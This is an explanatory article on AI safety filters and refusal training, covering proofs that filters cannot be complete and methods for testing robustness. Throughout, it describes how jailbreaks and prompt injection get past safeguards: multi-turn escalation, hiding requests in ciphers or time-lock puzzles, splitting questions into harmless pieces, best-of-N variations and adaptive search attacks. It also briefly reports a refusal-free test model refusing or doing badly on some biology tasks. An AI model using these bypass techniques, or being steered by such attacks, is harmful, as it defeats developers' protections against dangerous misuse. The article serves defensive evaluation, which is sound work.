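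A filter can detect an attack spread over several turns only if it reads the whole exchange. Fable's cybersecurity classifiers do. 10a Labs, one of the outside testers, found that they responded to the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared. In the test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, they fired after 27 turns on average. Waiting for the pattern to emerge avoids blocking innocent opening questions, but the model may already have helped with part of the attack by then.

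Xin and colleagues tested one attack that escalates gradually over several turns, and it succeeded on 43% of requests against GPT-4o without a filter. LlamaGuard flagged 95% of the prompts and only 11% of the answers, so the attack seems detectable mainly from its prompts, though they write that the final harmful answer remains detectable.

Neither filters nor refusal training can determine a user's intent from an ambiguous prompt. Vetting customers, as Anthropic does for Mythos, provides information that the conversation lacks. Developers can use that information more easily with a filter, because they can switch the filter off for an approved account.

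### When the weights leave the developer

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run the model without its filters. Refusal training is stored in the weights, so it still affects users who don't try to remove it. But Qi and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning can disable refusals, and Arditi and colleagues found that a direct edit to the weights can too.

A company that builds a service on an open model can add its own filter, as Xin and colleagues did in their tests, and keep it in place for its customers. The choice of filter matters because attackers can practise on any filter whose weights are public. McKenzie and colleagues found that attacks developed on one system can also work on another, with a 33% success rate. They recommend filters that differ from public models, for example through fine-tuning on private data.

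Fine-tuning through a developer's service is an intermediate case, because customers can change the model's behaviour without receiving its weights. Even harmless training data can weaken refusals, but the developer's filters stay in place. Google's filter against reciting books kept working after researchers fine-tuned Gemini, although much of the text got past it.

Weights can also be stolen. Anthropic thinks that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it doesn't believe that such states are currently prioritizing this. Anthropic's classifiers would not stop someone who had stolen the weights. Refusal training would be only a weak obstacle, since Anthropic itself makes a version of the model without it for testing. Even that version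 showed some tendency to refuse a small fraction of biology tasks or do them badly, though Anthropic doubts that this affected its conclusions.

### Relying on one method or on both

Refusal training makes the most sense as the main safeguard where the possible harms are varied and a single bad answer does limited damage. It covers every subject the model can discuss, without developers having to write and maintain a separate classifier for each. A model can also decline part of a request and help with the rest, whereas most filters can only block an answer or let it through.

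Relying on a filter makes more sense for a narrow and very dangerous subject, because the developer can set it to be far more cautious than the model, replace it within weeks and lift it for approved customers. Filters also suit content that a program can match against a record, such as copied text. But a developer who dropped refusal training altogether would depend entirely on the filter. Mistral came close to this in Xin and colleagues' test, where 28% of requests still succeeded behind OpenAI's moderation service because the model itself stopped almost nothing.

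On a hosted service, using both filters and refusal training is usually worth the extra false alarms, provided that they fail on different prompts. A filter that checks only the prompt's wording may miss the same disguised requests that get past the model. If the filter checks the answer, the attacker also has to get an answer that is useful to them but looks harmless to the filter.

Anthropic has added a slower layer behind filters and refusal training. It keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, the kind of check that UK AISI recommended. Business customers lose some privacy, and a harmful answer may reach the attacker before anyone spots the pattern.

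## Can any filter be secure in principle?

No filter can catch everything harmful from every possible model and still let all useful answers through. Researchers have proved several versions of this claim, but the proofs rely on assumptions that real models and attackers only partly meet.

### Hiding a request behind a computation

A filter usually has far less computing power than the model it protects. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that attackers can exploit this gap.

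Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The maker multiplies two large prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, to get $n$, and picks another number $r$. The solution is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Someone who knows only $r$ and $n$ has to square $r$ over and over, $t$ times in a row, and as far as anyone knows, extra processors don't help. The maker knows $p$ and $q$ and can shrink the exponent to $2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$ first. Take $p = 5$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. The solver squares ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 55, and ends at 16. The maker reduces 1,024 to 24 and finds that $2^{24} \bmod 55$ is also 16. The shortcut saves little here, but if $t$ is a billion, it replaces a billion squarings with a few thousand multiplications.

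In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using a puzzle's solution as the key. To avoid suspicion, the attacker hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in ordinary text. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose each token. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, then has the model write a harmless-looking prompt. Both look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the prompt looks like any other. The target model recovers them from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

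The theorem for input filters applies to any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. For each such source, there is a model and a way of making harmful prompts for it such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

"Much faster" here means that if solving the puzzle takes about $t$ steps, the filter takes fewer than about $t^c$ steps, for some $c$ between 0 and 1. With invented values of 0.5 for $c$ and a trillion for $t$, the theorem would cover filters that take fewer than about a million steps. A filter with a tenth of the model's computing power may fall outside the theorem. Ball and colleagues conclude that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability", which is a stronger claim than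 they prove.

The target model is also a special construction. Ball and colleagues defend this by arguing that an outside auditor, who can't inspect a model's weights, needs a filter that works for any model. That is fair for auditors, but a developer only needs a filter for its own model, and ordinary chatbots don't search their prompts for hidden random numbers.

Other versions of the theorem cover slower and more powerful filters, but they require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or to have a public key for encrypting requests. Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it. Their proof for these filters requires a shared secret and a hidden watermark that survives the rewriting, but no known watermark survives every kind of rewriting.

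### Harm that appears only later

Ball and colleagues prove a different theorem for output filters. For any model that gives harmless, sufficiently varied answers to some prompt, there is a second model and a measure of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's harmless answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The second model puts the puzzle in its answer. Making a puzzle is quick, so the model can make one that is far too hard for the filter to solve, and the harm appears when someone later solves it.

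The result therefore depends on harm that the filter can't detect in the text. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of hidden harm is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Instructions for making a weapon are less likely to meet this condition, because the user has to be able to read them. A user could use the computing time needed to unlock hidden instructions, but only if the model had hidden them.

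The paper's theorems support the conclusion that an outside filter can't guarantee safety for every model someone might build. An earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), drew a broader conclusion in its title.

### Judging what an output means

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, make two arguments against filters that judge the meaning of a text.

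Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A program might run a long calculation and do something harmful only if the calculation finishes. To classify it correctly, a filter would have to determine whether the calculation ever finishes, and no general procedure can do that for all programs. A malware filter therefore can't classify all possible code correctly.

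Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. The theorem also rules out only a filter that never lets malware through and never blocks harmless code. A filter that rejected every program it couldn't verify would block all malware, but also a lot of useful code.

The second argument does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a user tells the model to encode its answer with a code the user can reverse. The encoded answer carries the same information, so a filter based on meaning should treat it like the original. But any harmless text could be the encoded form of a forbidden one. In a private codebook, a sentence about the weather could stand for a step in a forbidden recipe. Without information about which codes the user can reverse, a filter can be consistent only by blocking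 everything or nothing.

This proof assumes that the model can carry out any encoding the user describes, and that the filter sees only the answer. A filter that also reads the prompt, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, may find the encoding there, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such filters. But if the prompt describes the encoding as a program, the filter may have to run the program to find out what it does, and then the limit from Rice's theorem applies again.

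A developer could avoid both problems by approving every permitted prompt and answer in advance, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table. Even a list of two answers can leak information across conversations, because the answers can stand for 0 and 1. In theory, a user could recover a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 requests.

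### Harmless answers that add up

Attackers can also collect useful pieces without encoding anything. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its separate functions can have innocent uses, so a user could request each one in a new conversation and then combine them. The user needs to know how the pieces fit together, but the model may explain that too. The argument becomes trivial if the pieces are too small. A model that supplies single letters reveals nothing, because the user must already know the text to put them in order.

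In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), the researchers measure how much an attacker learns this way. Take a forbidden question with one correct answer. The attacker gives that answer a probability of $p_0$ before talking to the model and $p_1$ afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is

$$\text{IIL} = p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The logarithm measures how much the probability has grown, and multiplying by $p_1$ gives less weight to growth that still leaves the attacker unsure. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the leakage is 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

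One experiment used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that the filter Llama Guard 3 had flagged as unsafe. Small attacking models split each question into harmless-looking ones, put these to a larger model and combined the answers, while Llama Guard checked every prompt and answer. For comparison, the same attacking models used an existing jailbreak that repeatedly rewrites the question.

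| Attacking model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Splitting | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewriting | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama-8B | Splitting | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama-8B | Rewriting | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Splitting the question leaked more and triggered the filter less often, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be chance. Each attack typically took about six exchanges. Answering a multiple-choice question correctly is only a proxy for being able to do harm, and an attacker might find some of the same facts in a textbook.

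### The price of limiting leakage

To guarantee safety against this kind of attack, a filter would have to limit the total leakage. Glukhov and colleagues define a limit, $\varepsilon$, on the average leakage from a set number of requests. The limit must hold for the most revealing requests an attacker could choose, and for every attacker in a specified range of prior beliefs. If each answer leaks at most $\varepsilon$ and the answers don't depend on one another in certain ways, $m$ answers leak at most $m\varepsilon$. Under this bound, keeping the total to at most 0.1 over 20 requests would require a limit of 0.005 per answer. If the answers do depend on one another in those ways, the bound has an extra term.

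One filter that meets the limit simply withholds answers at random. If the most revealing answer would leak $L$ on average, the filter passes on the model's answer with probability

$$a = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L},\, 1\right)$$

and otherwise returns an empty reply. With a limit of 0.005 and an $L$ of 1, it answers one request in 200. Wherever the developer uses this filter, honest users get only the fraction $a$ of the model's usefulness.

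A more selective filter could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a bound for every filter that meets the leakage limit. The information an honest user gets from an answer can't exceed the sum of three quantities: the leakage limit, the uncertainty that would remain about the user's question after learning the answer to the attacker's question, and any information that would move the attacker towards a permitted answer. A question about poetry has almost nothing to do with weapons, so the second quantity is large and the bound hardly restricts what the user can learn. If a vaccine researcher needs nearly the same facts as someone making a weapon, the filter can't be both safe and useful to the researcher.

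The proof makes the trade-off exact, but a developer can't easily apply it. Calculating $L$ would require knowing what every relevant attacker already believes and which question would help them most. The total also covers only requests that the developer can trace to one person, but attackers can open several accounts or ask another company's model.

### A guarantee against copying

Copying looks easier to rule out, because the developer has the works that the model shouldn't reproduce. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, propose a standard called near access-freeness. It compares a model $p$ with a "safe" model trained without a particular work $C$. The model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work $C$, prompt $x$ and output $y$,

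$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^k \cdot \text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

Adding this up over all outputs substantially similar to $C$ shows that the model is at most $2^k$ times as likely to copy the work as a model that never saw it. If $k$ is 10 and the safe model would produce something similar by accident once in a trillion attempts, the real model does so at most about once in a billion.

One of their methods for meeting the standard is an output filter. The developer splits the training data so that each work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The system then draws an answer from the main model and discards it if the main model was more than $2^k$ times as likely to produce it as at least one of the half-models. Suppose the main model has an 8% chance of reciting a passage, and the half-model that was not trained on it has a one-in-a-trillion chance. The ratio is 80 billion, so the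 filter rejects the passage. The same test can catch close paraphrases, which MemFree cannot.

Discarding answers weakens the guarantee a little, because the remaining answers become more likely. If half of the answers pass, $k$ rises by 1. The guarantee also covers only outputs, so a model could hold its whole training set in its weights and still meet the standard, as Vyas and colleagues note. The split works only if copies of a work aren't in both halves, which is hard to ensure for a novel that thousands of web pages quote.

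### Models that meet the standard and still copy

Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-freeness can allow word-for-word copying. One problem is that $k$ may depend on the prompt. In another method, Vyas and colleagues combine the two half-models directly by giving each output the smaller of its two probabilities, then rescaling these values to sum to 1.

Suppose a user describes the ideas of a poem. One half-model recites the poem with certainty, and the other, which never saw it, would produce it once in a trillion attempts (the numbers are invented). The smaller of the two probabilities is zero for every other output, so after rescaling, the combined model always recites the poem. It still satisfies the standard's inequality, but with a $k$ of about 40, which permits a copying probability of 100%. Cohen proves that there is a training method that has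 this flaw for every work whose ideas set it apart from the rest of the training data. The prompt need not contain any of the work's wording, much as an image generator can draw Mario from a description that doesn't name him.

A developer could require the same small $k$ for every prompt, but each answer can still reveal up to $k$ bits of the training data. Cohen constructs models that meet the standard for any $k$ above zero and still let a user rebuild the entire training set. With $k = 10$, rebuilding a novel of 500,000 characters, or 4 million bits, would take about 400,000 prompts, and no single answer would resemble the novel.

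These models are contrived too, and Cohen grants that near access-freeness may give useful protection in practice. He also considers an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi good evidence that the filter can fail, although they tested a modified version.

Cohen proposes a different guarantee, for users who aren't trying to copy. It bounds the risk of copying, $\kappa$, for a user who would have copied with probability at most $\beta$ if the model had never seen the work. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single example, gives roughly

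$$\kappa \approx e^s \beta N$$

where $s$ is the privacy setting and $N$ is the number of copyrighted works represented in the data, provided that no work's protected content appears in more than one training example. With $s = 5$ and $N = 200{,}000$, a user who accepts a 10% risk needs a $\beta$ of about 3 in a billion. (Cohen gives one in a million for this case, which doesn't fit his formula.) He guesses that a conscientious user could reach somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion, and calls the result "mostly theoretical". It offers nothing against adversarial prompts, because a user who sets out to copy isn't covered.

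### Do real attacks fit the theory?

Ball and colleagues tested a much simpler version of their idea on two deployed filters, using 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts as written and 88% when they were encoded with a simple letter-shifting cipher. Google's ShieldGemma let through 79% and 92%, respectively. These percentages include every prompt that passed the filter, whether or not it led to a harmful answer. Ball and colleagues also describe a follow-up by Fairoze and colleagues (2025), in which production models from Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral decoded hidden requests and answered them.

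These results show that a filter can miss a request that the model can decode, but they don't test the theorem. Undoing a letter-shifting cipher takes almost no computation, so the filters didn't fail for lack of computing power. A developer could train them on ciphers or decode the common ones first. The model in the theorem also searches for hidden requests without being told to, whereas a real model needs an instruction to decode something. The filter can see that instruction, and Anthropic trained its first input classifier to block prompts that set up a private code.

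As models get better at following long instructions and running programs, attackers could use harder codes, which would bring real systems closer to the conditions the theorem assumes. Splitting a question into harmless parts is the more practical concern, because it already works for attackers using small models and needs no cryptography.

### Reading the model's internal states

The theorem about input filters covers only filters that see nothing but the prompt, so it doesn't apply to a filter that reads the model's internal states. In the construction, the target model solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and then processes it in plain form. A probe on the model's activations could look for signs of harm at that point, without having to solve the puzzle itself.

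A probe can be insecure even if no impossibility proof applies to it, because it can still misread the activations. Glukhov and colleagues left such methods out of their 2023 analysis and doubted that anyone could easily guarantee the methods' reliability. A probe also can't detect harm that the model hasn't represented, such as a side effect of a business plan that becomes apparent only when someone carries out the plan. If an attacker splits a request across separate conversations, the activations in each one may reflect only an ordinary question.

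### When is it enough to make attacks expensive?

Much of computer security relies on making attacks require more resources than attackers have, and even a time-lock puzzle is safe only until someone has done the computation needed to solve it. Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should treat filtering as a security problem too, and add access controls and user monitoring.

Monitoring should work well against attacks that leak a little information at a time. If each of the 8,000 requests in the bit-by-bit example has a 0.1% chance of alerting the developer, the chance that none of them does is about 0.03%. Monitoring works much less well against the splitting attack. With Llama-8B as the attacker, the biology questions led to an average of 0.03 flags per attack, so closing an account at the first flag would have stopped at most 3% of attacks.

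The hard work also has to fall on the attacker. In Ball and colleagues' construction it falls on the filter, because the attacker can make a puzzle quickly and the filter would have to solve it. Attacks on real systems have taken more effort. For example, people needed an average of 27 hours to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's original classifiers. But if the method then spreads, only the first attacker has to spend that time, and everyone else can use the method until the developer repairs the filter.

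How hard a filter needs to be to bypass depends on what the attacker wants. A filter against piracy can be far from perfect and still work, as long as extracting a novel is more trouble than buying one. But 27 hours of work would hardly deter someone prepared to spend months making a weapon.

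## How should the robustness of a safeguard be tested?

A sound test lets skilled attackers study a safeguard and keep changing their prompts until something gets through. Many published tests instead reuse old jailbreaks, which can make a weak safeguard look almost perfect. The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and how the answers are judged, so it is hard to interpret without those details.

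### Setting up the test

Testers first have to decide what the attacker can see. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how changing the prompt would affect the model internally. Some services reveal the probabilities of possible tokens, which help an attacker tell whether a failed prompt was close to working. Most chatbots show only the finished text.

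Testers should normally assume that the attacker knows how the safeguard works, though how much knowledge to assume depends on how the developer releases the model. Designs leak, and people can sometimes reconstruct them, as they did with Stable Diffusion's hidden list of blocked concepts.

The choice of requests matters too. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports problems in several popular collections of test requests. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so one weakness can count many times. Another collection includes a request for a diagnosis that describes no symptoms, and a third includes a question about cannabis edibles, a topic GPT-4 discusses readily.

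Souly and colleagues assembled 313 requests in six categories that the major developers all prohibit. Someone with internet access could write a good answer to each within an hour, so the model's answers are easy to check and fairly safe to publish, but the requests can't be used to test whether a safeguard protects hard-to-find knowledge.

A small set of test requests gives an imprecise estimate of an attack's success rate. If an attack succeeds on half of 50 requests, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 5.5 points for 313 requests.

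Testers should also run the same attacks with the safeguard off. Otherwise, a low success rate might only mean that the attacks were weak or that the model didn't know the answers. For refusal training, the nearest equivalent is testing a helpful-only version of the model. These runs need a secure environment, because nothing else limits what the model does. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that it had recently changed the security of its frontier evaluations and still had work to do.

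Finally, a safeguard that blocked everything would stop every attack, so testers also have to measure how often it refuses ordinary traffic. Anthropic's first classifier prototype did well in its bug bounty but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Testing harmless prompts that look suspicious also helps show which users a safeguard hinders, but the refusal rate on them overstates how often most people would be refused.

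### Why old attacks mislead

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their developers had usually tested them against a fixed set of known attacks, or against automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

Two of the twelve tests measured resistance to jailbreaks. The other ten concerned prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a message or document that will be read by an AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as email). The victims differ, but in both cases an attacker looks for text that gets past a safeguard.

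The researchers' attacks repeat four steps. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores the results, selects the most promising and uses them to write the next batch. In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes new prompts based on the target's responses, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. Another version uses reinforcement learning to update the attacking model based on which prompts work.

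The table shows results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, and the adaptive attack is the search. The number of queries is the median across scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Queries needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
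| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard looked perfect against the fixed attack. PIGuard also held up best against the adaptive attack, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which only change how the system presents text to the model, barely reduced the agent's usefulness but gave almost no protection.

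The fixed attack also scored 0% against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, whereas the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who tested a new defence on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack could therefore report a perfect score for a defence that did nothing. Running the same attack without the defence would reveal the mistake.

The other five defences did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, had a reported success rate of 2%, which the search raised to 96%. RPO, which adds a protective instruction to the prompt, failed on 98% of jailbreak requests. Adaptive attacks also beat StruQ, Data Sentinel and circuit breakers in every case.

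Keeping the defense's design secret helped only a little. MELON runs the agent a second time with a substitute task that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this design and 95% with a full description.

More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every defence they faced. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario that the search attempted once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

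These results show that the defences can fail, but not how much effort it takes to beat them, because the researchers deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power. They also tested each defence on its original kind of task, so the twelve scores can't be used to rank the defences. Three of the four filters were small classifiers, and the study did not include anything like Anthropic's much larger system.

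### Deciding what counts as a success

In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, most of the answers were empty or incoherent. Many tests had counted any answer without a refusal as a success, even if it was useless.

Souly and colleagues' own grader, StrongREJECT, has a language model decide whether the answer is a refusal and rate how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

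$$(1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the specificity rating and $c$ is the convincingness rating. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625. A refusal scores zero, and so does a vague answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

Five paid raters scored 1,361 answers, and graders were compared against the median rating for each answer, which was taken as correct. The table uses a scale from 0 to 1, except in the last column, where 1 means that a grader ranked the jailbreaks in the same order as the raters did and −1 means the reverse order.

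| Grader | Average overestimate | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI moderation | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, written instructions | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases was misleading as a way to choose the most dangerous jailbreak. OpenAI's moderation service had a fairly small average error only because most answers were harmless. On answers that people judged at least partly harmful, its average error was 0.76. StrongREJECT did well and the HarmBench classifier did almost as well, though StrongREJECT's developers ran the comparison.

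Part of the overestimate arises because jailbreaks damage the answers. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without refusal training that would have answered anyway. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

Disagreement between graders is still a problem. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions. These attacks ranked first by the first two measures and last by the third. When the researchers read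 the final answers from one model, 31 of the 50 were only translations of the request back into English.

The low figure is probably closest to the truth for translation, but the trained classifier didn't always give the higher success rate. It gave 0% for an attack that hides requests in fiction, while Qwen3 gave 37.3%. Nobody had checked either grader against human ratings in this test, and Qwen3 had also helped construct two of the attacks.

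An automated attack can exploit the grader instead of the model. In tests of StruQ, the attacking model earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed little about the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* therefore checked every successful attack by hand. At a minimum, testers should grade the final result with a different grader from the one that guided the attack, and have people check samples of the attack's successes and failures.

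Agents are harder to grade because the evidence may be spread over a long series of actions. The AI Security Institute has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

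$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once within 1,000 attempts and more than a 99% chance within 5,000. A report therefore has to specify whether its attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

Repeating a request also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 100 harmless answers to the same request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

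Another of Nguyen and colleagues' tests shows both effects. They sent Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. On a single try, none of the three graders counted a success. When the model answered each request 100 times at a common default setting, the search for refusal phrases counted a success on every request, the trained classifier on 80% and Qwen3 on 50%. One researcher's informal reading gave about 42%. The model could evidently produce some harmful answers without a jailbreak, even though it had refused every request the first time.

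Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving unmodified requests the same number of attempts as the attack, because otherwise a new jailbreak may get credit for what repetition alone would have achieved. The number and arrangement of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In one test on the model Vicuna, repeated rewriting could use up to 25 answers and succeeded on 64% of requests, while the fiction attack could use only one and succeeded on 32%. When both could use five, rewriting succeeded on 16% and the fiction attack on 66%. Rewriting also had fewer starting points in the second test, so the number of answers may explain only part of the change.

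Extra attempts at a request help only if they produce different answers. If a system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating the prompt amounts to a single attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) suggests counting the distinct answers to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means nearly all the answers were different.

### Predicting a patient attacker

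Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how the success rate grows with the number of attempts when each attempt is a random variation of the request. This method later helped to extract novels from Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of 159 harmful requests when each was asked once, unaltered. With random variations, it complied with 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

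The formula for independent attempts doesn't fit these numbers if every request is equally hard. A 41% success rate within 100 attempts implies about 0.5% per attempt, and at that rate nearly every request would give way within 1,000. Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted much better:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

ASR is the share of requests for which at least one of the $N$ attempts succeeded, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. Fitting this curve to the two results for Claude gives $a \approx 3.2$ and $b \approx 0.28$. The fitted curve predicts about 62% success within 1,000 attempts and 88% within 100,000.

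Plotting an attack's success rate against the number of attempts would let developers estimate the risk from attackers who can make more attempts than the developers can test. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 text attempts to predict the success rate after 10,000, and were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that the attack broke most often.

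Growth slows because the requests differ in difficulty. If $p_i$ is the chance of success per attempt on request $i$, the expected share of $n$ requests that an attacker breaks is

$$\text{ASR}(N) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ 1 - (1 - p_i)^N \right]$$

As an invented example, suppose that each attempt gets past the safeguard 10% of the time for half of the requests and 0.01% of the time for the other half. One attempt per request succeeds on about 5% of the requests, 100 attempts on about 50%, and 10,000 on about 82%. Nearly all of the easy requests succeed within 100 attempts, so further gains depend on the hard ones.

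Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that this mixture doesn't produce a true power law. Under a power law with a fixed exponent, once few requests remain unbroken, every tenfold increase in attempts would reduce their number by about the same factor. Biroli finds that the factor grows, so a power law would underestimate the success of an attacker who makes many attempts. This could help explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were sometimes too low.

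Biroli's own model has five parameters and uses tests with up to 100 variations to predict results for 10,000. The evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments added noise directly to the numbers that represent the prompt, which users of a hosted chatbot can't do. Neither curve covers an attacker who learns from failed attempts. Such an attacker could improve much faster, and one new idea could make all the remaining requests easy.

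### When no attack succeeds

A test without a single success still leaves room for a small failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit of

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at 95% confidence. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For the 2,600 failed attempts to get Getty's watermark out of later versions of Stable Diffusion, the limit is about 0.12%.

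At a rate of 0.12%, someone who made another 2,600 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. A test with no successes is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can make more attempts than the testers did. To lower the upper limit on the success rate to 0.001%, the testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose testers send 26 different prompts 100 times each, and each prompt works either nearly every time or never. Even if all 2,600 attempts fail, the testers have tried only 26 prompts, so as many as 11% of similar prompts might still work.

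Most importantly, the limit applies only to prompts from the same source as the tested ones. The filtered model that McKenzie and colleagues tested stopped an existing attack every time but usually failed to stop one designed to defeat it. Repeating the existing attack, however many times, would not have revealed this weakness.

### Benchmarks, experts, bounties and outside evaluators

A benchmark is a fixed set of requests or attacks with a standard way of scoring the answers. It takes little effort to run and repeat, so developers can use it to compare two versions of a safeguard or check that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. But developers can train on the published attacks, deliberately or not, and a good score is then weak evidence that the safeguard will resist new ones.

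Expert red-teamers can discover new attacks and show how much work those attacks take. UK AISI's testers, for example, needed only a few hours to build a new jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. A developer who wants to know whom a safeguard will deter learns more from the hours an attack takes than from its success rate. But the hours depend on the testers, who get faster with practice and may have seen similar systems before.

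A bug bounty brings in more people and a wider range of ideas, but its organiser has little control over how hard they try. The setup can also limit what they can do, as in Anthropic's bounty for Opus 4.8, where participants couldn't fully automate their attacks. People may keep a valuable jailbreak to themselves if the prize is too small.

Success rates per attempt are particularly unreliable in such competitions. In the competition run for *The Attacker Moves Second*, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. A prize for the shortest successful prompt gave participants a reason to keep submitting variations of prompts that already worked, and they may have done so more in one challenge than in the other.

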